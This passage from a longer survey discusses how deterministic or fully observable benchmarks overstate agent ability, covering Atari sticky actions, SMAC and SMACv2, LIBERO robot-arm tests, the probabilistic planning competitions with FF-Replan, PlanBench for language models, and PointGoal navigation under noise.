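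Ecoffet and colleagues then evaluated Go-Explore with sticky actions. After the search, a second phase trains a neural network to reproduce the best sequences despite random disturbances, so the network has to learn how to recover. The final network averaged more than 43,000 points with sticky actions, almost four times the previous record. They argued that an agent may exploit determinism in training as long as the final test includes chance, just as engineers may train a robot in a simulator that they can reset. This seems right for problems that have a good simulator, but it means the result is not comparable with those of agents that had to cope with chance while they learned.

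Sticky actions became common but not universal. Gymnasium, the library many researchers now use to run Atari games, applies them with a probability of 0.25 in its current versions of the games. But older versions without them remain in use, and DeepMind reported the main results for MuZero, one of the best-known Atari agents, with random no-ops and human starts.

### StarCraft teams that know only the time

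The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) has 14 battle scenarios from StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, sees only its surroundings, and fights alongside its teammates against the game's built-in AI. By 2022, the best learning methods won nearly every battle in most scenarios. Ellis and colleagues suspected that these methods could win largely by repeating fixed sequences of actions, because each scenario always begins with the same units in the same places.

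Two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX, were each used to train agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. In four scenarios, including 3s5z (three stalkers and five zealots on each side), MAPPO's version won as often as agents with full observations. In two battles between large groups of marines, it won often, but clearly less often than agents with full observations. It learned nothing useful in a battle of two colossi against 64 zerglings, where QMIX's version did well. The only scenarios in which both versions failed were corridor, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

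These agents were not completely blind, because both versions of MAPPO also received SMAC's list of currently available actions, which includes an attack on an enemy only when that enemy is in range. An agent could learn a rule that depends on this list, such as "at step 20, attack enemy 3 if possible". The experiment still shows that many scenarios need very little observation, but it doesn't show that a fixed sequence of actions would win them. The four failures are also inconclusive, since a winning sequence may exist that the agents didn't find.

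QMIX estimates how much future reward the whole team can expect from its actions. Ellis and colleagues also tested how much these estimates depend on the situation on the battlefield. They trained a second network to predict the estimates from the time step alone, with every feature of the battle masked. Its typical error was 5–10% of the average estimate for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%, not much worse than that of a network given every feature.

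This result supports the first experiment but is weaker evidence. Suppose a team is nearly certain to win, and its expected reward is 10.0 for attacking one enemy and 9.8 for attacking another. A network that predicts 9.9 for both is only 1% off, but its predictions don't show which enemy to attack.

### SMACv2 and its partial observability test

Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which changes the battle in every episode. It draws each team at random from three types of unit and varies the starting positions. Either the two teams face each other as mirror images, or enemies surround the agents from four directions. Sight and attack ranges now depend on the type of unit, as they do in the real game.

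The policy that saw only the time step failed to learn a good strategy on any SMACv2 map, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often. Masking all the features raised the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value in the new scenarios, compared with at most 7% in the old ones. The most important single feature was the enemies' health. Ellis and colleagues removed the changes separately and found that the random teams and random starts together explained the added difficulty.

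SMACv2 was also harder for agents with full observations. Win rates were roughly even when the two sides had equal numbers and very low when the enemy had extra units, especially in battles of 20 against 23. Adding more agents to both sides made little difference. All these results come from three training runs per method, so small differences between methods mean little.

Random battles make observations necessary, but they don't ensure that agents lack important information. In SMAC, units can see farther than they can shoot and start close to their enemies, so each agent usually sees what it needs. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent knows something that another needs and can't infer.

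The extended partial observability challenge from Ellis and colleagues hides enemies from some of the agents. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Each of the others gains the same ability with probability p, and otherwise can't see that enemy for the rest of the episode. The recommended setting is p = 0, with six agents against five enemies. The challenge also removes the list of available actions. When Ellis and colleagues left the list in place, results differed little between p = 0 and p = 1, which suggests that the list had been revealing much of the hidden information.

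At p = 1, the methods came close to solving several scenarios, but at p = 0 they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and p = 0.5 was nearly as hard. It's unclear how much of this large effect reflects weak agents. The agents can't send messages and would have to signal through their movements, and nobody has shown how often an ideal team could win that way.

MessySMAC, which Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the original SMAC scenarios but adds random errors to the observations and more variation to the starting states. The observation errors test whether agents can cope with unreliable sensors, which SMACv2's random teams do not test.

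### Robot arms that repeat their demonstrations

Researchers have recently raised the same suspicion about vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The usual test is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Developers train a model on 50 demonstrations of each task, then test it on the same tasks. Many models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

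Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that the standard test's scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions. They changed the objects, their positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings, and ran three models 50 times on each task. When they removed the salad dressing, a model still reached for its usual place and closed the gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with gibberish, the arm moved almost exactly as before. Two of the models, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units in the simulator. A newer model, π0.5, still worked with shifts of up to about 0.4. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did, a difference that the standard test had not shown.

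*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change and found large differences between them. The score of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, fell from 97% to 92% when the background textures were changed, to 60% when the camera was moved, and to 37% when the arm started in a different pose. With a blank instruction, the model did about as well as with the normal one on one of the four groups of tasks, and much worse only on the longest tasks.

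These models still use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the external view, three models still succeeded 43–67% of the time using the wrist camera. But blacking out a trained model's cameras doesn't show that the task requires sight, because the model has never learned to act without it. The StarCraft experiment avoided this problem by training its agents without observations.

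*Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (Wang, 2026) reports a closer equivalent for LIBERO, in which replaying the nearest demonstration without correction succeeded in 70% of episodes. Most of LIBERO therefore requires little more than a look at the scene and a recorded movement.

An agent can also memorise movements from its training data and still use what it observes. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that a popular type of robot policy works like a lookup table, finding the training image most like the current one and recalling the movement that followed. It reports that even images of cats and dogs made such a policy output a movement from its training data. The policy is closed-loop because each new image leads to a new lookup, and it can correct small errors as long as the demonstrations contain something similar.

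Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, openly built such a lookup table. Their program trains no policy. It finds several moments in the demonstrations that resemble the present one and blends the movements that followed them. They compared it with nine trained models on LIBERO and on 420 of the altered tasks from LIBERO-Plus. The table shows results for the lookup and five of the models.

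| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus sample | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | −12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | −14.9 |
| Lookup, no policy training | 91.7% | 82.4% | −9.3 |
| X-VLA | 94.5% | 64.5% | −30.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2% | 27.9% | −54.3 |
| π0-FAST | 90.6% | 25.7% | −64.8 |

The memoriser's score fell less than any trained model's, and it rose from seventh place to third. The opposite happened to the Brute. Many of the changes in LIBERO-Plus affect how the scene looks, and a lookup can still succeed if it matches the scene to the right moment in a demonstration. A small drop on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned more than its demonstrations.

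Moving the objects is a better test of that. When Wang shifted every object by 6 cm, a lookup with a small learned correction fell from 93% to 54%, and SmolVLA fell from 79% to 36%. In a separate task in which two simulated arms pass a cube, Wang placed the cube outside the area the demonstrations covered. The corrected lookup succeeded at 2 of 338 positions, and a standard trained policy succeeded at 4.

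In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on LIBERO with 22 kinds of disturbance, some of which resemble sticky actions more closely. Delayed commands cut success to 48% of its normal level on average, and randomly dropped commands cut it to 70%. DQN lost far less with sticky actions, but it had trained with them, whereas these models had not trained with the disturbances. The delays may also have been more severe than sticky actions, so the larger losses don't prove that the models replay memorised movements.

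Blocking part of the camera image reduced success the most, to 33% of its normal rate. The disturbances also revealed differences between models that the ordinary test could not. CogACT succeeded in 94% of 200 undisturbed episodes and AVA-VLA in 95%, a difference that could easily be luck. In 13,200 disturbed episodes, CogACT succeeded in 58% and AVA-VLA in 50%.

More varied training removes some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional successful runs in altered scenes. Its score on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68% to 80% overall and from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a different starting pose. A year later, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% overall and 96% with altered starting poses, but found that changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remained difficult.

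## Planning benchmarks, from probabilistic competitions to language models

The first International Probabilistic Planning Competition, held in 2004, was for problems with random effects. The winning program could observe every step of a task but planned as if nothing would go wrong. Planning here means working out what to do from a written model of the task, which lists every action, its possible results and their probabilities, so the program doesn't have to learn by trial and error.

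### How FF-Replan works

Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the winner. Most of its rivals treated each problem as a Markov decision process and weighed the possible results of an action by their probabilities. FF-Replan discards the probabilities:

1. It converts the problem into a deterministic one, in which every action has a single known result.
2. It passes this problem to FF, a fast planner for deterministic problems, which returns a list of actions leading to the goal.
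3. It performs the next action on the list and observes the state that follows.
4. If the plan covers that state, it carries on.
5. If not, it calls FF again from the new state, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

FF-Replan's policy is therefore closed-loop, but it prepares for nothing in advance.

There are two ways to do the conversion. In the competition's version of blocks-world, the gripper sometimes drops the block it is picking up. Single-outcome conversion keeps only the most likely result of each action, so the gripper never drops anything in the converted problem. All-outcomes conversion turns each possible result into a separate action, here "pick up and hold" and "pick up and drop", so FF can plan as if it controlled which result occurs. The 2004 winner used single-outcome conversion, and Yoon and colleagues later tested the all-outcomes version.

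### Results by domain

The competition ran each planner up to 30 times on each problem. A server sent the current state, the planner replied with an action, and the server drew the result at random. The planner could always see the full state.

Across the 20 problems for which Yoon and colleagues list results, the winning version of FF-Replan reached the goal in a total of 414 of 600 trials. The best rival without hand-written advice, a learning system called Classy, reached it in 355. The later all-outcomes version reached it in 532.

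Fourteen of the 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a failed action does little more than cause a delay. The other six were more varied, and three of them contained dead ends, states from which the goal cannot be reached. The table gives successes out of 30.

| Problem (2004) | Dead ends? | FF-Replan, likeliest outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
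| Filing papers | No | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Air travel | No | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, with roadside help for flat tyres | No | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving, without roadside help | Yes | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with slipping discs | Yes | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The air travel result shows the danger of keeping only the most likely outcome of each action. Each flight in that problem ends with a "complete" action that rarely works, and the planner has to repeat it until it does. The most likely outcome is that nothing happens, so no flight ever arrives in the converted problem and FF finds no plan.

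The two driving problems are close to a controlled comparison. Both involve random flat tyres, but in one the driver can call for a spare, at a penalty that doesn't affect the success count. Both versions of FF-Replan succeeded every time in that problem and 7 times in 30 in the other. Another planner succeeded every time in both, so the best achievable score differed little, if at all. The random flats lowered FF-Replan's success rate only when they could strand the car.

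*Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (Onder, Whelan and Li, 2011) describes Probapop, a planner in the same competition that commits to a whole sequence of actions in advance, without observing their results, and adds backup actions to improve its chance of success. In the paper's example, a student needs one recommendation letter and each professor sends one on time with probability 0.8, so asking two professors raises the chance of getting a letter to 96%. Probapop reached the goal in 6 of 30 trials with roadside help and 7 of 30 without it. Observing the road thus gave FF-Replan 24 more successes than Probapop when it could recover from a flat tire, and no more when it couldn't. Each result comes from a single problem with 30 trials, but a gap of 24 is too large to be luck.

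Probapop attempted only four of the competition's 24 problems, partly because its software was slow. The contest also suited it badly because, as Onder and colleagues note, the organisers had designed every domain for full observability. In blocks-world, for instance, a blind planner could not schedule a second attempt at picking up a block, because the action was illegal if the first attempt had worked. The organisers had to help with a workaround.

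FF-Replan did not enter the probabilistic track in 2006. A planner called FPG won it, according to the International Planning Competition (2006). Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan on the track's nine domains, each with 15 problems.

| Domain (2006) | Dead ends? | FF-Replan | FPG | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks-world | No | 86% | 63% | 100% |
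| Elevators | No | 93% | 76% | 100% |
| Random | No | 100% | 65% | 5% |
| Zeno (air travel) | No | 100% | 27% | 7% |
| Drive | Yes | 71% | 56% | 9% |
| Exploding blocks | Yes | 52% | 43% | 31% |
| Pitchcatch | Yes | 54% | 23% | 0% |
| Schedule | Yes | 51% | 54% | 1% |
| Tireworld | Yes | 82% | 75% | 91% |

FF-Replan averaged 77% across the domains and FPG 54%. FF-Replan even led in three of the five domains with dead ends, which seems to contradict the 2004 driving result. Yoon and colleagues examined two of these five and found the problems easier than their descriptions suggested. In exploding blocks, planners had much less need to account for explosions than in 2004. Many tireworld problems required no careful choice of route, and in the others FF-Replan seemed to have been lucky with its tyres. Yoon and colleagues also credited its speed, since planners that reason about probabilities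 often ran out of time on large problems. A label such as "stochastic, with dead ends" was therefore a poor guide to whether reasoning about chance would help on a problem.

Success rates also did not reflect how many unnecessary actions a planner took. In blocks-world, FOALP, the entrant that solved everything, averaged 37 actions, while FF-Replan averaged 73 in the trials it completed. A tighter limit on actions would have turned some of FF-Replan's successes into failures.

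### When a surprise can't be undone

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems a planner loses something by making deterministic. They called these problems "probabilistically interesting". An informal online summary, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, gives their conditions as follows:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
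- Where two paths part, the agent has a choice of actions that affects which one it takes. If luck alone decides, a better planner can't do better.
- At least one dead end is avoidable, but not trivially so. Somewhere on the way to the goal the agent must have two actions that could both still lead there, one of which is more likely to end in the dead end.

The last condition excludes most of the 2004 problems. A dropped block is never a dead end, because the agent can pick it up again. The condition also excludes dead ends that no choice makes less likely, and dead ends that can be reached only through an action with no chance of success, since any planner would reject that action.

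Little and Thiebaux's smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to bring someone who will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Single-outcome conversion keeps only the most likely result of climbing, a safe descent, so the planner chooses to climb. All-outcomes conversion keeps the fall as a separate action, but the planner can choose the safe descent instead, so it also climbs. Either way, the person survives 60% of the time, whereas calling for help always works.

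One conversion solves this example by giving each result a cost of −log p, where p is its probability, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to go exactly as written. Calling for help has a cost of 0 (−log 1), while a safe climb has a cost of about 0.51 (−log 0.6). But this method compares single sequences of events, so it ignores how easily a plan can recover when something goes wrong.

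Yoon and colleagues proposed repairing FF-Replan with hindsight optimisation. The planner draws a list of random numbers that fixes the result of every future action, much as Ng and Jordan's conversion does, and solves the resulting deterministic problem. It repeats this for many lists and takes the action that most often comes first in the solutions. The planner has access to the future outcomes in each list but can't choose them, so a plan that depends on luck works only for the lists in which that luck occurs. A simpler idea was to try each available action in simulation, let FF-Replan finish the task many times, and compare the average results. A prototype of this simpler method clearly improved on FF-Replan in the 2006 exploding-blocks problems.

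### The triangle tireworld

The standard probabilistically interesting problem is the triangle tireworld. A car must drive from one corner of a triangular road map to another, and each move between neighbouring towns causes a flat tyre with probability 0.5. A car with a flat can't move until the driver fits a spare, and only some towns have spares, so a flat in a town without one leaves the car permanently stuck.

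In the smallest version, the short road passes through one town, which has no spare tire, while the long road passes through three towns that each have one.

- On the short road, the car makes two moves. It is stranded if the first causes a flat, so it arrives 50% of the time. A flat on reaching the goal doesn't matter.
- On the long road, the car makes four moves and changes its tyre in each town where it needs to. This takes 5.5 actions on average (four moves and 1.5 tyre changes), and the car always arrives.

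According to Trevizan and Veloso's *Trajectory-Based Short-Sighted Probabilistic Planning*, the shortest road in problem number n succeeds with probability 0.5²ⁿ⁻¹. Exactly one policy always succeeds, and every other policy succeeds at most half the time.

| Problem number | Shortest road | Road with spares | Either road if tyres never went flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
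| 3 | 3.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.0002% | 100% | 100% |

The best achievable score is 100% with or without flats, so all of the loss comes from the choice of road. In a test with reliable tyres, the two planners would score the same, or the one that takes the short road would score higher because it uses fewer actions.

All-outcomes FF-Replan has an action called "drive without a flat" for every road, so it tends to take the shortest route. It detects a flat immediately, but by then it has no useful action left. The −log p costs don't help. Each move has a 0.5 probability of causing a flat, so every move has the same cost under either outcome, and the lowest-cost plan is still the one with the fewest moves.

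Large versions of the problem are also hard for planners that do use the probabilities. Trevizan and Veloso tested UCT, a method that simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. It succeeded in all 50 rounds of every problem they tried up to number 25, but in only 4 of 50, on average, at number 60, where the optimal policy has to cover about 10⁷⁰ states. Their own planner, which works out a full policy for the likelier events nearby and uses rough estimates beyond them, succeeded in every round of every problem. A low score on a large tireworld problem may therefore reflect the problem's size, so the small versions better test whether a planner takes chance into account.

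### A better deterministic model

*Generalizing the Role of Determinization in Probabilistic Planning* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2017) showed that a deterministic model can solve the tireworld, even though the problem seems to rule this out. If the planner assumes that every move causes a flat, the short road appears impossible, because the car would get stuck in the first town without a spare. The only plan left is the road with spares, which is the optimal policy for a triangle of any size. A move that doesn't cause a flat differs from what the planner assumed, but does no harm.

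They find a suitable model by brute force. For the smallest problem in a domain, their program tries every way of keeping one result per action, simulates the replanner with each, and picks the one with the highest success rate, using cost to break ties. It then applies the same choice to the larger problems. They tested this on ten problems from each of four domains, with 50 rounds per problem:

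- In the triangle tireworld, the learned model succeeded in every round. So did FF-Replan with the likeliest outcome, but only because of how it happened to break a tie between two equally likely results. The all-outcomes version got rapidly worse as the triangles grew.
- In air travel, the learned model again succeeded every time, as did all-outcomes FF-Replan. Keeping the likeliest outcome failed almost always, for the same reason as in 2004.
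- In ordinary blocks-world, every planner succeeded every time.
- In exploding blocks, even the best deterministic model had any success on only three of the ten problems.

For exploding blocks, Pineda and Zilberstein let the planner prepare for up to k unexpected results before it fell back on the deterministic model. The planner solved 214 of 500 rounds with k = 1 and 252 with k = 3, compared with 200 for all-outcomes FF-Replan. They report the best k from 0 to 3, which slightly favors their method. An earlier planner from Trevizan and Veloso, which reasons explicitly about probabilities over a short horizon, solved 250.

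The result is evidence against the claim that replanners must fail on such problems, but it doesn't show that a planner can ignore chance. Pineda and Zilberstein's program accounted for chance before the test, when it chose its deterministic model by simulating the real probabilities many times on a smaller problem. It then used that model on the larger problems.

### How the competitions changed

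Yoon and colleagues suggested that future organisers screen problems with a replanner and keep those on which it does badly. The 2008 competition did include the triangle tireworld. Yet RFF, another planner built on FF, won the fully observable probabilistic track, according to the International Planning Competition (2008). Teichteil-Königsbuch, Infantes and Kuter explain in *RFF* that the planner starts with a deterministic plan, finds the points where chance could take it off that plan, and calls FF again from each one. It continues until the probability of leaving the planned paths falls below a threshold. RFF thus plans for unexpected outcomes before acting, but at the time it did not treat dead ends specially.

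The competitions added hidden information more slowly. The 2006 event introduced a conformant track, where a planner gets no observations and must find one fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting state, whatever happens. In *6th International Planning Competition*, Bryce and Buffet (2008) kept that track and announced another for partially observable probabilistic problems, which still needed more entrants to go ahead.

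A partially observable track finally ran in 2011. *A Survey of the Seventh International Planning Competition* (Coles, Coles and colleagues, 2012) reports that the track drew six planners, one more than the fully observable track, and that the organisers dropped the conformant track for lack of interest. The organisers also adopted a new language for describing problems, partly because of the debate that Little and Thiebaux had joined about whether the old problems tested probabilistic planning properly. The new language could express tasks in which many random events happen at once, such as controlling the traffic lights at several junctions.

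Planners based largely on UCT won both tracks. PROST, which won the fully observable track, still used deterministic versions of the problems for its first estimates. Both the problems and the entrants had changed since FF-Replan's success, so the results don't show which change mattered more.

The scoring also changed, so that on each problem 0 meant doing no better than a planner that did nothing or acted at random, and 1 meant matching the best entrant. Planners no longer got credit for results they could have achieved without planning. The score didn't measure how close a planner came to the best achievable result, since the best entrant may have been far below it.

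### PlanBench

Planning tests for language models started again with deterministic problems. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench in 2022. Subbarao Kambhampati, who led the group, had earlier worked with Yoon, Fern and Givan on a hindsight version of FF-Replan. PlanBench's best-known test describes the rules of blocks-world in plain English, along with the starting arrangement and the goal. The model writes a complete plan, and a program checks whether it works.

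The model gets no feedback while it writes its plan, but it doesn't need any because the starting state is known and each action has a predictable effect. The test measures only whether the model can find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

Scores on the standard problems, which have three to five blocks, rose quickly. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of them. In September 2024, Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati reported 63% for the best ordinary language model and 98% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. On problems with six to 20 blocks, o1-preview solved 24%. They also used a disguised version that keeps the puzzle the same but replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. No ordinary model reached 5% on this version, while o1-preview solved 53%.

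In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp tested newer models on harder deterministic problems, from domains used in a 2023 planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planner that Coles and colleagues record as the winner of the main deterministic track in 2008 and 2011. Disguising the names lowered GPT-5's score, but less than it had lowered earlier models' scores. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum for current ones.

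Disguising the problems changed the assessment of 2024's language models far more than adding a little randomness changed the assessment of FF-Replan. The disguised problems are still fully observable and deterministic, so a deterministic benchmark can overstate an agent's planning ability for reasons unrelated to partial observability or randomness.

### Language models and random effects

PlanBench has one test in which the arrangement changes unexpectedly partway through a plan, and the model has to write a new plan from there. This resembles the last step of FF-Replan, except that the model receives a description of the change, and nothing else unexpected happens while the new plan runs.

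To isolate the effect of chance, researchers would need to give the same model the same problems twice, once with reliable actions and once with actions whose outcomes are random, and let it observe and replan both times. No published study seems to have done this with PlanBench's problems. Comparisons between different games are a poor substitute. Zihan Wang and colleagues, in *RAGEN* (2025), trained small language models on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with reliable moves, and on Frozen Lake, where the ice is slippery. The two games also differ in their rules, goals and solution lengths, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the ice. Tests with unknown starting facts have the same problem, and mostly come from studies of whether language-model agents ask for or look up the information they need.

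The planning competitions suggest what a paired test might find. In ordinary blocks-world with a clumsy gripper, a language model could replace FF in FF-Replan, and it would only need to write another plan after a dropped block. Suppose it writes a valid plan 98% of the time, has to replan after five drops, and fails the task if any of its six plans is invalid. If the errors are independent, its success rate falls from 98% to 89% (0.98⁶). The ranking of models would probably stay much the same, because success would still depend on writing valid plans.

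Dead ends could change how models rank. A model that always proposes the shortest valid plan would get full marks on PlanBench's blocks-world problems but reach the goal only half the time in the smallest triangle tireworld. A model that took care to choose routes with spare tires would gain nothing from it on PlanBench, and might lose marks where the test asks for the optimal plan. The 2004 driving problems would separate these two effects, since one version allows recovery from every flat and the other doesn't.

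## Simulated navigation with sensors removed and noise added

Nobody has run the paired comparison with PlanBench's problems, but researchers have run one in PointGoal navigation (PointNav), where simulated robots find their way around buildings. They tested agents with and without an exact position sensor, and with and without random errors in movement. Removing the sensor reduced performance far more than adding the errors, but the two effects are not independent.

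### The task and its scores

The agent starts at a random place in a building it has never seen and receives a goal, such as a point 5 metres north and 3 metres west of where it started. It has a camera but no map. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by a fixed angle, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 cm of the goal in some experiments and within 36 cm in others. Most of the experiments use Habitat, a simulator from Facebook AI Research, with three-dimensional scans of real buildings.

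The success rate ignores how far the agent wandered on the way. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, takes this into account:

SPL = (1/N) × Σᵢ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, lᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three episodes. The agent succeeds in the first two, walking 10 metres and 12.5 metres, and fails the third by stopping half a metre short. Its success rate is 67%, and its SPL is (1 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 60%.

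### The ideal version and the realistic one

In version 1 of the test, a sensor gave the agent its exact position and heading at every step, and no noise was added to its movements or camera images. The only important information it lacked was the layout of the building beyond its view. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019* (2019) lists a best SPL of 80.5% for agents with only a colour camera. Soon afterwards, an agent called DD-PPO, which learned from 2.5 billion simulated frames, succeeded in 99.6% of episodes.

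The organisers then made the task more like a real robot's work. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020) describes the changes in version 2.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | Exact at every step | No sensor |
| Movement | Exact | Random errors measured on a real robot |
| Camera | Clean | Noise in colour and depth |
| Hitting a wall | The agent slides along it | The agent stops |

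The movement errors come from LoCoBot, a cheap wheeled robot whose testers commanded it to make particular moves and measured where it ended up. *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (Datta, Maksymets and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures used. When the robot moves forward, the average error is 1.4 cm along its path and 0.9 cm to the side, and it turns by about half a degree. When it turns, its heading is off by 1.3° on average. The simulator draws a new error for each action from Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions centred on these averages. Version 2 adds Gaussian noise to the camera's colour image and imitates the errors of a real depth sensor.

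Each error is small, but heading errors matter more the farther the agent travels. An agent that misjudges its heading by 5° will be 87 cm off course after 10 metres, more than twice the maximum distance from the goal at which version 2 counts a stop as a success.

### The fall from 99.6% to 0.3%

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation* (Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents with 99.6% success in version 1 had 0.3% success in version 2. The lower figure comes from the Habitat team's entry on the challenge's public leaderboard.

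The agents had learned to use a sensor that version 2 took away, so the result is a less clear case of a clean test overstating ability than it looks. In version 1, the sensor kept the goal's direction and distance up to date as the agent moved. In version 2, the agent was given the goal's location only at the start and had to keep track of it from then on, which it had never needed to do. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman, 2020) attributes DD-PPO's failure to "its reliance on perfect odometry", meaning exact information about its own movement. The paper's own agent, built for noisy conditions, won the 2020 challenge with 27.5% success.

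The collapse is weak evidence of how well an agent could learn to do without the sensor, as with the robot arms whose cameras Fei and colleagues blacked out. But training without the sensor helped only slightly. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an agent trained this way had an SPL of 0 after 100 million frames and 15% after 2.5 billion, with no noise.

### Separating position from noise

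Datta and colleagues varied the position information and the movement noise separately, and added no noise to the camera images. They ran 994 episodes in 14 buildings that the agents had not seen in training. The table gives success rates.

| How the agent knows its position | Exact movement | Noisy movement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sensor | 94.8% | 92.4% |
| No help beyond the goal's initial coordinates | 9.9% | 2.8% |
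| Adding up its intended moves | 31.1% | 2.3% |
| Estimating each move from depth images | 53.5% | 6.0% |
| Classical mapping software | 70.8% | 70.0% |

(The first, second and fourth agents retrained with noise before the noisy test.)

Noise lowers the score of an agent with the sensor by 2.4 points, while removing the sensor lowers success by 85 points even when every movement is exact. Many of these failures were near misses, in which the agent generally headed the right way but stopped in the wrong place. Datta and colleagues report a softer version of SPL that replaces success or failure with the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agent covered. An agent that heads straight for a goal 10 metres away and stops half a metre short scores 0 on the ordinary measure and 95% on the soft one. When movement was exact, the agent with no position information scored 73% on the soft measure,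 against 87% for the agent with the sensor.

The third row of the table shows how hidden information and noise interact. If every movement is exact, an agent that knows its start and its own actions can work out its position by adding up its movements, a method called dead reckoning. Only collisions make the sum wrong, and because this agent never corrects its estimate, one collision can spoil the rest of the episode. Removing the sensor should therefore barely lower the best achievable score in a world without noise. Once movements are noisy, the sum drifts, so without the sensor the agent's position becomes hidden state that it has to infer from what it sees.

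The classical system in the last row builds a map, estimates its own position on it and plans a route. It succeeded 70% of the time without the sensor, so 6% should not be read as the limit under noise. It was inefficient, though, and its SPL fell from 48% to 27% when movement became noisy. Datta and colleagues credit its success to hand-written rules for following the route, which include an occasional random move in case the robot is stuck.

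Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, ran a stronger version of this experiment. They trained an agent with all of version 2's movement and camera noise but restored its exact position sensor. It succeeded in 99.8% of episodes. They conclude that missing position information is the main cause of the drop between the two versions, and perhaps the only one.

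That conclusion is right about which repair works best, but it doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the hidden position and how much from noise. Partsey and colleagues restored the position and left the noise. Datta and colleagues' results partly cover the opposite case, in which the position stays hidden and the movement noise is removed. Removing that noise raises dead reckoning from 2% to 31%, and estimation from images from 6% to 54%. Noise does little harm when the agent has an exact position sensor, and position is much easier to infer when movement is exact. The two losses therefore overlap, and an evaluator can't simply add them up.

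### Recovering the position from images

Visual odometry estimates an agent's movement by comparing successive camera images. At each step:

1. A neural network takes the last two images and estimates how far the agent moved and how much it turned.
2. The agent uses this estimate to update the goal's position relative to itself.
3. The navigation policy receives the updated position in place of the sensor's reading.

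If g is the goal's position relative to the agent, d the estimated movement and θ the estimated turn, the new relative position is

g′ = R(−θ)(g − d)

where R(−θ) is a rotation by θ in the opposite direction. A goal 5 metres ahead is 4.75 metres ahead after a forward step, and 30° to the right after a 30° turn to the left. If the agent really turned only 28°, its estimate of the goal's position is now about 17 cm wrong, and every later error adds to this one. The result is a crude kind of belief: a single best guess, with no record of how uncertain it is.

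Zhao and colleagues trained their network on a million pairs of images. They used a separate model for each type of action, which raised success on the validation set (buildings set aside for checking agents during development) from 68% to 75%. They also used the fact that swapping two images should reverse the estimated movement. On the challenge's test set, their agent succeeded 71.7% of the time, with an SPL of 52.5%. Most of the gain required no change to the navigation policy. A policy trained with an exact sensor succeeded 69.8% of the time when they replaced that sensor with their odometry.

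Partsey and colleagues reached 94% success and 74% SPL on the 2021 test set. Their final system used ten times as many image pairs as their first, a larger network, and mirror-image copies of the data. These changes raised success on the validation set from 64% to 96%. The navigation policy's weights stayed the same, so the entire 32-point gain came from better estimates of position.

Visual odometry worked less well in unfamiliar buildings. When Partsey and colleagues moved the agent to a different collection of buildings, with longer routes, success fell from 99.8% to 94.4% with the exact sensor and from 96.0% to 79.4% with visual odometry. Further training of the odometry on the new buildings raised success with it to 85.6%.

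### Whether the test was solved

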